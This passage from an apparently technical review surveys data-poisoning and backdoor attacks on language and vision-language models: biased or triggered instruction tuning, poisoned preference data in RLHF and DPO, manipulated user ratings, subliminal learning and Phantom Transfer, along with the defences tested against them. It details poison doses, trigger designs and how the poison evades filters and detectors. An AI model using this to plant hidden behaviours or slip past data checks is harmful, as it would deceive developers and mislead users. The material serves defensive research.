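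where $x$ is the user's request, $p$ the hidden instruction, $X_t$ the set of requests on the chosen topic, and $\oplus$ means joining two texts. The name "virtual prompt injection" comes from this definition, but no one injects anything at the time of use. Any user who asks about the topic sets off the behaviour.

Their main example was an instruction to be subtly negative about Joe Biden. They poisoned the training data of Alpaca, a 2023 model built by tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama on 52,000 examples. A clean Alpaca gave negative answers to 0% of 200 test questions about him. The share was 26% with 26 poisoned examples, 40% with 52, and 44.5% with 520. Adding more poisoned examples did not raise the share further, probably because some of the questions are purely factual. Spreading 520 poisoned examples over all topics, as Shu and colleagues did, produced a share of only 10.5%.

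Putting the hidden instruction in the clean model's prompt also gave only 11%, so 520 examples changed this small model's behaviour more than a direct instruction did. Poisoning raised negative answers about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model is harder to sway on subjects that pretraining covered at length, and Shu and colleagues' result with the invented brand fits that idea.

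A second payload was meant to make the model add a fixed, harmless line to any Python code it wrote. With 520 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems. This payload was harder to plant and began to work only at about 260 examples.

The best defence tested was to have ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and drop the weak ones. The poisoned answers follow an instruction that has been removed from the example, so they tend to fit the remaining request badly and score low. Filtering reduced the code payload and the negative slant on Biden to the level of a clean model, but worked less well on abortion. Asking the poisoned model to be accurate and unbiased barely reduced the slant.

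### Larger models and their appetite for poison

These early studies disagreed about model size. Wan and colleagues found larger models easier to bias but harder to make fail at their tasks. Shu and colleagues found them more likely to insert adverts, though a middle-sized model learned needless refusals fastest. Yan and colleagues found that going from 7 to 13 billion parameters had little effect on the political slant but made the model less likely to insert the planted line of code.

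In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The three kinds of poisoned example were helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Biden, and code that was safe when the prompt gave one year and insecure when it gave the next. A judge model scored the behaviour from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score each model had received before tuning.

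They then fitted a regression of the gain on the logarithm of the number of parameters. After five passes, the coefficients were 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the code backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gains about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 more. The first two trends are statistically significant, but the third, for the only one of the three attacks that has a trigger, is not ($p = 0.129$).

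The judge rewards specific, convincing answers, so a larger model may score higher partly because it writes better answers, and not only because it learns the poison faster.

In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions learned less from the poisoned examples. Bowen and colleagues can't say whether the large versions were unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable, though the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of its size. With Gemma 2 excluded, all three trends are significant after five passes.

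Taken together, these results seem to show that larger models are quicker to learn any consistent pattern that makes sense as an answer, such as a political slant. They may be better at ignoring poison that looks like noise, such as nonsense answers or a stray line of code, and Yan and colleagues suggest this as the explanation for their code result. Nobody has tested that distinction directly. Bowen and colleagues varied the model and used fairly few poisoned examples, between 25 and 100. When Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data instead, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack barely changed.

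### Poisoned pictures

Multimodal models go through a similar stage, visual instruction tuning, which uses images together with requests and good responses. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) replaced the captions of a few ordinary pictures with a jailbreak prompt, a text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and left the pictures unchanged. During training, the model learned to associate those pictures with the jailbreak text. An attacker could then show it one of them, ask for a description, and follow up with a harmful request.

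The researchers used LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and 9,198 training images. With a single poisoned image, 60.0% of harmful requests succeeded, and with 92 images 83.5% did, compared with 8.8% for the same model tuned on clean data. (The paper gives the 92-image dose as 0.01% in places, but 92 of 9,198 is 1%.) These figures are for the more effective of two jailbreak texts; the other reached 28.1% with 92 images and 0% with one. The choice of test requests also makes the attack look stronger, since the researchers kept only those that at least one existing method could get past a model's defences.

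Tao and colleagues stress that the poison is hard to filter out or remove, but their results are less alarming than their summary. Dataset builders often use software that scores how well a caption matches its picture. 78% of the poisoned pairs passed such a filter, but for that test the researchers had appended the original caption to the jailbreak text. In a separate experiment, poison in that form succeeded only 17.1% of the time. Clean tuning on 10,000 further examples cut the strongest attack's success rate from 83.5% to 20.3%, close to the 21.6% that plain harmful requests achieve on the original LLaVA. However, the weaker jailbreak text's success rate rose from 28.1% to 39.6%.

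Training only the small network that connects the vision encoder to the language model barely planted the backdoor. Training a few middle layers of the language model planted most of it, so the backdoor seems to be in the language model.

Other attacks alter the image but leave its subject recognisable. *TrojVLM*, described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), makes a model insert a fixed text into otherwise sensible captions and answers. The same work also describes *VLOOD*, which does this without access to the victim's original training data.

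Planting several such backdoors at once used to fail because the model confused the triggers. In a four-trigger test on Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, an older method produced the right planted output for 40.8% of triggered pictures and another trigger's output for 46.2%. *MTAttack*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Pang and colleagues, solved this by designing all the triggers together. Each trigger moves a picture into its own region of the vision encoder's embedding space, far from normal pictures and from those with other triggers. With four triggers, the attack succeeded 95.6% to 99.4% of the time on three models, including Qwen2.5-VL.

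The attack needs access to the victim's vision encoder, but many models use a public one. A detector built to find such poison did only somewhat better than chance, and the attack still succeeded 96.8% of the time after the fifth of the data it rated most suspicious was discarded. Further tuning with twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones left the success rate above 80%. Blurring, cropping and compressing the pictures barely helped, though the researchers had designed the triggers to withstand those changes.

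Until recently, each image trigger produced an output that the attacker had chosen before training. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes an attempt to remove this limit in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3-VL. The model learns to describe the trigger picture, and the tests use trigger pictures that were not in the training data. If this works reliably, an attacker could poison a model once and choose the message afterwards.

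### Newer models and commercial services

Tests on text models in 2025 and 2026 suggest that attacks can work with fewer poisoned examples and produce more ordinary-looking behaviour. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model mention a chosen name on one type of writing task. With ten poisoned examples in a training set of about 1,000, the average success rate across twelve models and sixteen variants of the attack was 38.8%. The best variant exceeded 70% on eleven of the twelve models. The models otherwise behaved normally, and their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within one point of the originals. The effect was mostly confined to the targeted task, much as it was when Wan and colleagues poisoned only two tasks.

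Some newer payloads raise the model owner's costs instead of changing opinions. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, the attacker poisons 2% of the training examples that ask for a short summary. The attacker wants the model to write a long summary when a particular phrase comes before such a request, so that the owner pays for the extra text. The tests cover Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. When the phrase was absent, a judge scored the poisoned Qwen3-0.6B's short summaries 3.628 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.629 for a clean copy's.

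Crude backdoors now look easier to remove than carefully designed ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean tuning cut the success rate of backdoors with simple triggers to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and below 5% in a small Llama 3.2 model, but that triggers the attacker had optimised in advance stayed effective. So a developer who removes a test backdoor triggered by a rare word has learned little about whether tuning would remove a skilled attacker's backdoor.

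The published tests of commercial services used older models than those now on sale. When Bowen and colleagues sent their poisoned data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2024, OpenAI's checks disabled the GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models that had learned to answer harmful requests. The checks did not block a GPT-4o with a strong political bias, which a filter for dangerous content would not be designed to catch. They also did not block a GPT-4o trained on disguised harmful examples mixed with 98% innocent text, and that model refused only 4% of harmful requests. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini partly did with 2% poison. Yan and colleagues also used the service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo negative about Biden in 29% of answers, against 0.5% for a clean model. Adding a request for unbiased answers helped more than it had on Alpaca, but 12% of answers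 were still negative.

In these commercial tests the researchers were the customer, so they could choose all the training data. An outsider would have to slip examples into the customer's files, for instance as a contractor who writes answers or as the publisher of a dataset that the customer downloads. The best time to act is probably before the customer sends those files, when they can still be checked. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training examples first, so that the wording an attacker relied on does not reach the model. Yan and colleagues considered having a language model write new answers for the whole dataset but decided against testing it, because it could change the quality of the data too much. One reason to accept some change in quality, given in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, is that nobody yet knows how to remove such backdoors effectively from a model already in use.

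## Poisoning two stages of post-training at once

A backdoor planted during instruction tuning has to survive preference training to work in the finished model. Preference training usually works against the backdoor, because much of it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. But outsiders also supply preference data, and an attacker who poisons a small part of both datasets can be more effective than one who poisons either alone.

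### Annotators who choose the worse answer

The reward model used in RLHF, $r$, learns to score answers by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all the preference pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the answer the person preferred, $y^-$ the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the safe answer two points higher, an honest pair costs 0.13 and a pair with swapped labels costs 2.13. An attacker who swaps the labels only on prompts with a trigger therefore pushes training towards a conditional rule, as in instruction tuning.

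In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who ends harmful requests with a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. They used a public Anthropic dataset of 42,537 pairs about harmlessness. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Poisoned pairs | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
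|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (about 4,250) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 212 swapped pairs, the reward model already tended to score the harmful answer higher whenever the trigger appeared, and its ordinary accuracy did not reveal this.

But the reward model is only used to train the assistant, here with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The backdoor appeared in the finished assistant only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, although 3% was enough if PPO made two passes over the data or the poison covered a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker.

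One reason for this robustness is that the assistant, not the attacker, writes the answers during PPO, so the reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the assistant happens to produce one. Suppose a well-behaved assistant complies with one triggered request in 10,000. At a 5% poisoning rate, it would see about 2,100 triggered prompts during PPO and would probably never write a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that annotators disagree so often that RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels.

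The experimental set-up helped the attacker in some ways. The developer reused the annotators' prompts for PPO, and nobody checked the labels. For simplicity, the researchers also left the poisoned examples in the data for the earlier supervised stage, but they state that the attack works without this.

### A small dose in each dataset

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the two stages separately and together. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their instruction-tuning set held 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that paired a harmful request with a refusal. They poisoned 2% of those 4,500, or 90 examples, by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained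 the trigger and almost none that didn't. The researchers counted any agreement as a success, even a bare offer to help, so the rate measures how often the models agreed more than how harmful their answers were. They therefore also had a clean reward model score the answers.

Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO reduced the success rate to about zero. The command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived clean DPO almost intact, but their preference pairs were unrelated to commands, whereas Sanderson and colleagues' pairs directly opposed the backdoor in their model.

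DPO, which needs no reward model, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of instruction tuning, and $\beta$ is a constant. This is the reward model's cost again, with an answer's score replaced by how much likelier the model has become to write it. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion model after DPO. The counts of pairs assume that the team used all 42,537.

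| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Total poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4% (180) | none | up to 180 | 0% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 213) | about 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (about 425) | about 450 | 100% |
| none | 1.5% (about 638) | about 640 | 92.8% |
| none | 2% (about 851) | about 850 | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe this as a fixed budget of 1.5% that works better when split, but adding the percentages is misleading because they refer to datasets of very different sizes. The 2% plus 0.5% combination, which they call a larger budget, contains about a third fewer poisoned examples than the combination that beat it. Splitting still helps if we count examples, since about 450 across two stages did slightly better than 640 in one.

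They also coin the term "single-attacker illusion" for attacks that look negligible when tested one at a time. The term fits the poisoned refusals, whose effect clean DPO eliminated, but not the poisoned preference pairs, which reached 92.8% alone.

Other work on DPO gives mixed evidence on how easy it is to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that poisoning a carefully chosen 0.5% of the preference pairs did about as much damage to Llama 2 7B as poisoning a random 4%. To choose those pairs, the attacker needs a copy of the model trained on the clean data, and the best pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models tested. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO with 10% poisoned pairs taught two models to prefer the poisoned answer almost every time (98.7% and 99.6%),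 but this preference only partly carried over to their answers to new prompts. DPO's objective allows this, since an answer can become a thousand times more likely and still be too unlikely for the model to write. Poisoned instruction tuning probably helps by making the harmful answer likely before DPO begins.

### Why PPO needs both

With PPO, neither dataset's poison worked alone and the two together largely succeeded. The main runs combined 2% of the refusals with 5% of the preference pairs. On the 8-billion Llama, the clean reward model rated triggered answers as more harmful only when both datasets contained poison, and 0.5% of the refusals was enough for a clear effect. The 1.7-billion Qwen model resisted even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. (The paper labels its grid of PPO success rates as coming from that same small model, which must be a mistake if the model resisted.)

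PPO's objective suggests why the attack needs both. It looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL term measures how far the model has drifted from the instruction-tuned one. This objective has a known exact solution. Write $c$ for complying with a harmful request and $f$ for refusing it. At the optimum,

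$$\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi(f)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f)} \times e^{(r(c)-r(f))/\beta}$$

So the odds of complying are the odds after instruction tuning, multiplied by a factor from the reward model. The next table gives the chance that the model complies with a triggered request, using invented numbers except for $\beta=0.3$, which matches the experiments.

| | Clean reward model (refusal scores 2 points higher) | Poisoned reward model (compliance scores 2 points higher) |
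|---|---|---|
| Clean instruction tuning (complies 1 time in 10,000) | about 0% | 7% |
| Poisoned instruction tuning (complies 9 times in 10) | 1% | over 99.9% |

In practice, PPO takes a limited number of steps and only approaches this optimum. The 7% is probably too high, because a model that never writes a harmful answer during training can't learn that the reward model gives such answers high scores.

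This may also explain why poisoning 5% of the pairs was enough for Rando and Tramèr but had almost no effect on its own for Sanderson and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the supervised stage, so their main experiments already attacked two stages. They say the attack doesn't depend on this, but the newer result gives some reason to doubt that.

### Deactivated or removed

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, but their experiments are weak evidence for this. In the two-stage tests, poisoned preference training came straight after poisoned instruction tuning, so it maintained a backdoor that no clean training had yet suppressed.

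In one test with a clean stage in between, they poisoned the refusals, applied clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the pairs poisoned. The backdoor stayed suppressed in both Llama and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The formula predicts this, because the reference model for PPO was the one clean DPO had produced, and its odds of complying were low. However, a backdoor from poisoned DPO did persist through PPO with a poisoned reward model.

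Other papers support the idea better. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that models that safety tuning had apparently cleaned relearned the backdoor after a few passes of further training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted one backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter agent, trained a second over it and then trained the second away. The original malicious action almost always disappeared, but traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers of a model they examined. It isn't known whether an attacker could use such traces to revive the backdoor.

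### What a check on one dataset misses

An assessor might train a model on a suspect instruction dataset, then on a trusted preference dataset, and find an attack success rate of zero. That result holds only if the developer's own preference data is just as clean. To learn what a given level of poison would do, the assessor has to train on the developer's actual datasets in the order the developer will use them, and would still have to guess the trigger.

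Screening the preference data for odd-looking pairs is a poor substitute. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies poisoned feedback for image generators, tested several statistical detectors. The best caught 23.8% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 5% of the clean ones. If it did equally well on Sanderson and colleagues' text data with 1% poison, it would flag about 100 of the 425 poisoned pairs and some 2,100 clean ones. A reviewer can't simply look for harmful content either, because preference data about safety is supposed to contain harmful requests.

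Evidence so far suggests that two independent attackers are not much of a threat. Sanderson and colleagues put a different trigger in each dataset used to train Llama, and the attacks didn't reinforce each other. When a prompt contained both triggers, the model behaved much as it did with the preference-stage trigger alone. Independent attackers may even interfere with each other. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, newer backdoors erased about 56% of older ones before any attempt at cleaning. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the older backdoor's action never survived intact.

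The danger is one attacker who can reach both datasets, or two who agree on a trigger. A contractor whose staff both write model answers and compare pairs of answers would have that access. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of this has been studied less. The PPO version would also require control of more than 2,000 preference pairs in a dataset of this size, which is a lot for one dishonest annotator to corrupt unnoticed.

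Developers can make this harder by having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. In Anthropic's dataset, one annotator did both. Sanderson and colleagues also point out that some reinforcement learning uses no human judgements that an attacker could swap. One example is GRPO with rewards from a program that checks each answer. This only works for tasks with checkable answers, like mathematics.

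### Poisoning through users' ratings

An attacker who isn't a contractor may still reach preference data through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window. Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that these ratings can plant false knowledge, even though users can rate only what the model itself writes. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes makes a false statement, then rates that statement up when it appears. Training on the ratings makes the model more likely to repeat the false statement when answering ordinary questions.

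The experiment used one model, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, and a training method called KTO, which learns from ratings of individual answers instead of comparisons between pairs. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned to promote facts about invented animals. On two-option questions, the share in which the model gave the false option the higher probability rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the prompt. An attacker who could write the rated answers directly would have reached 97%. Scores on a small general-knowledge benchmark barely changed.

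For four false financial headlines, the model initially picked the false option about 27% to 32% of the time. Adding 1,000 poisoned ratings to 2,000 ordinary ones raised the share to 85%, and adding them to 10,000 ordinary ones raised it to 73%. Hilel and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary ratings offer little protection, but the larger number of ordinary ratings did weaken the attack somewhat, cutting the gain from 58 percentage points to 41.

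The researchers also made the model favour an insecure setting in Python code in 53% of test questions, up from at most 3%. They write that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift behaviour, but this experiment used about 2,000, or 40% of the training data. The questions had fixed answer choices, so these figures don't measure how often the model would make a false claim or write the insecure code unprompted.

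Companies do train on such ratings. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, which may have helped make the model too eager to please. Those ratings came from ordinary users who were not coordinating. Planting a fact would be harder, because the attacker's ratings would be a far smaller share of the total than in these experiments, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that providers may already filter them.

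## Poisoned fine-tuning data that looks harmless

Most of the poison described so far is visible to someone who knows what to look for, such as a film review with the wrong label or a refusal changed into a compliant answer. A developer can try to filter it out. There may be nothing to filter out in subliminal learning, where a model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on the data. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

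### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

In the best-known experiment, one model (the teacher) receives a hidden instruction to love owls and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard answers that contain anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same model (the student) on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that Cloud's team also transferred misaligned behaviour by training a student on a misaligned model's written reasoning.

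Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that the original team tuned through OpenAI's service, but much less consistent in open models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the original team found it for only four animals. In a replication, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The students named the cat as their favourite between 3% and 87% of the time, depending on the training method.

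Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect without language, in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that the training ignored. They then trained a student with the same random initial parameters to copy only the spare outputs, on images of pure noise. The student learned to classify digits even though it never saw a digit or a label.

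Their theoretical result, in the summary by Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, is that transfer is to be expected when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student. A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Write $\theta_0$ for the student's starting parameters and $\theta_0+d$ for the teacher's, where $d$ is a small change. On an input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J_x d$, where the matrix $J_x$ holds the sensitivity of each output to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

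$$s = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^{\top}s = \eta\,\lVert J_x d\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the change that made the teacher different, whatever $x$ is. For example, the teacher may have learned a preference for owls from text about owls, and the student still moves towards that preference by copying the teacher's numbers. The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from unrelated parameters, because its sensitivities then differ from the teacher's.

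This covers one small step on exact outputs, while a real student takes many steps on sampled text. Also, the teacher's parameters never changed in the owl experiment, because it only had an extra instruction. For that case, Hu, Koyejo and Potts prove that, averaged over the teacher's possible answers, no other system prompt fits the data as well as the one the teacher had. So the lists do contain information about owls, but the student does not always learn it in training.

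### Related models and training settings

Number lists transfer traits poorly between model families. Feng and colleagues had a Qwen model with a preference for cats write a million lists, then trained two students on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student built on Llama 3.1 did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Some of this gap may be due to Llama itself, since Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Traits also transfer poorly between families through a judge model's scores in reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no judge from a different family passed on its trait strongly enough to meet the study's criterion.

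Nief and colleagues went further and called the whole effect an artefact of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on, whose "rank" limits how complex it can be. In their tests, transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at middling ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred most. Training all the parameters also produced transfer, but it took far more data, around 500,000 lists for the cat preference.

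Nief and colleagues also found that a trained preference can depend on the system prompt. They trained a student to prefer wolves with Qwen's default system prompt in place. The best version named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A company that replaces the default prompt after tuning could remove most of such an effect without knowing it was there.

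Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. Preferences for animals and faces can also pass between models that process images, though *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the strength of the transfer varied with the target and the model.

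Feng and colleagues repeated two experiments by Dubiński's group with more substantial traits. In one, a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and students trained on those answers got better at counting letters. In the other, a teacher with a backdoor answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, and the backdoor passed to students through number lists. But those students copied the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, which an outsider who plants text in a dataset can't supply. The result is more of a warning to developers who train one model directly on another's outputs.

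### Phantom Transfer

Number lists would look odd in most training sets, and the attacker usually needs the victim's own model to write them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) changed the method to remove both obstacles. They had teacher models answer the 52,000 everyday instructions used to train Alpaca, with a hidden instruction to favour some person, country or religion and an open one to be concise. They then deleted every answer that matched a long list of related words or in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

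The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and the students were those two models, GPT-4.1 mini and the open model OLMo-2-13B. The four targets were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. The ASR was the share of 50 questions about favourites, such as a favourite country, that the student answered by naming the target. It was near zero for clean students and rose well above that in nearly every combination. The main exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target, perhaps because GPT-4.1 wouldn't adopt the persona of a Stalin admirer.

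Whether the teacher and student models were related hardly seemed to matter. In an extra test with Gemma 3 as the teacher, the attack success rate for Reagan was 96% in Qwen3-14B and 6% in Gemma 4, while for Catholicism it was 12% in Qwen3-14B and 38% in Gemma 4. An attacker can therefore expect to move some models towards some targets but can't easily predict which.

The paper counts eleven data-level defences, one of which is a control that discards a random tenth of the data. The other ten were:

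- two filters for unusual word frequencies, one of them calibrated on a clean version of the same dataset
- two reviews by a language model, one of which knew the target and the method
- a paraphrase of every answer by another model
- four statistical methods that look for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the examples
- a classifier trained on labelled poison from all four targets.

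No word filter or review flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for student models trained on Gemma's answers.

| Target | GPT-4.1: control | GPT-4.1: informed review | GPT-4.1: paraphrase | Mini: control | Mini: informed review | Mini: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
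| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. It cut the average attack success rate from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 mini. The trained classifier completely stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but not the other three attacks. Still, a developer who paraphrased the whole dataset would usually have ended up with a biased model.

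The failure of the informed review is less surprising given that GPT-5.1-mini had already screened the same data when the team built it. Feng and colleagues tried a different reviewer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the Catholicism data. They listed words that hint at the religion without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and about 1 in 200 examples contained one. Gemini rejected about half of those examples and 2% of the rest. Small Gemma students trained on the data Gemini had filtered named Catholicism about half as often, so some of the poison is detectable in the text, though only faintly.

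This suggests that Phantom Transfer works differently from the number lists. Draganov and colleagues think that models learn similar associations between wording and subject during pretraining, so one model's slightly British or devout phrasing has the same associations in another. One answer that their reviewer removed from the pro-UK set listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. The attack also worked better with open-ended requests, which allow more variation in phrasing.

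The attack needs a lot of poisoned data, which is a large practical drawback. The main datasets were entirely poisoned. When the team mixed in clean examples, success depended on the poisoned share, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that triggered backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. Someone who slips a few dozen examples into a large dataset would probably achieve little, but a vendor who supplies the whole dataset could do a lot. Training all of a model's parameters also makes the attack less effective. In Feng and colleagues' tests on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the Catholicism attack succeeded 53% of the time with a low-rank LoRA add-on and 14% with full fine-tuning.

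Draganov and colleagues also used a half-poisoned dataset to plant a conditional version, in which mentions of Reagan made students more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. Mentioning the United States had a similar but weaker effect, so the trigger was not precise.

They recommend that developers stop relying on inspection of the data alone, and also check where a dataset came from, examine it as a whole instead of one example at a time, and audit the finished model, preferably with access to its internals. Some evidence supports the last suggestion. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) could infer the subject of a model's fine-tuning from changes in its internal activity.

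### Tracing a trait back to its data

If nobody can see the poison by reading it, a developer might find it by its effect. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. One standard estimate, the influence function, is

$$\text{influence}(z) = \nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(q)$$

where $z$ is a training example, $q$ an example of the behaviour, $L$ the usual cost and $H$ a matrix that describes how sharply the cost curves around the current parameters. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on $z$ also makes $q$ more likely. The text of $z$ doesn't enter into it, so in principle a list of numbers can score as highly as an essay on owls.

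*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, September 2026) tested three such methods on number lists, using three models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters and three animals per model. The best method, EK-FAC, approximates the formula above. The other two compare only the directions of the gradients and had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

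EK-FAC sometimes worked very well. For a dog preference in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest scores transferred the preference as strongly as training on everything. Ranking whole lists instead and training on only the lowest-ranked ones made the student name dogs less often than an untrained model. For elephants, with the same model and method, the high-ranked and low-ranked data were much harder to tell apart. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, ranking whole lists had almost no effect except for dogs.

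Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences, but they suggest why whole lists are harder to rank than tokens. The signal seems to lie mostly in around 10% of tokens, at points where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. These tokens are scattered over many lists, so averaging the scores over a list dilutes the signal. Picking out those tokens directly worked better than attribution in most cases, but it requires several teachers with other preferences, which a defender won't normally have.

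Even a reliable attribution method would be of limited use for screening. The developer has to supply examples of the unwanted behaviour, so must already suspect it, and the team computed its scores from a model that had already acquired the preference. Attribution looks better suited to investigating after something has gone wrong.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts propose a method that looks for the system prompt that would best explain a dataset, without needing a prior guess about what the data teaches. It first adjusts a sequence of vectors, placed where the system prompt would go, until the unchanged model predicts the data well. Then it has the model put those vectors into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. In tests on number lists meant to pass on a preference for one of four animals, 18 of 20 runs produced a readable prompt that named the right animal, compared with 7 of 20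 for its closest predecessor and none for the other methods tested. It often named the animal even when models trained on the same lists hadn't acquired the preference.

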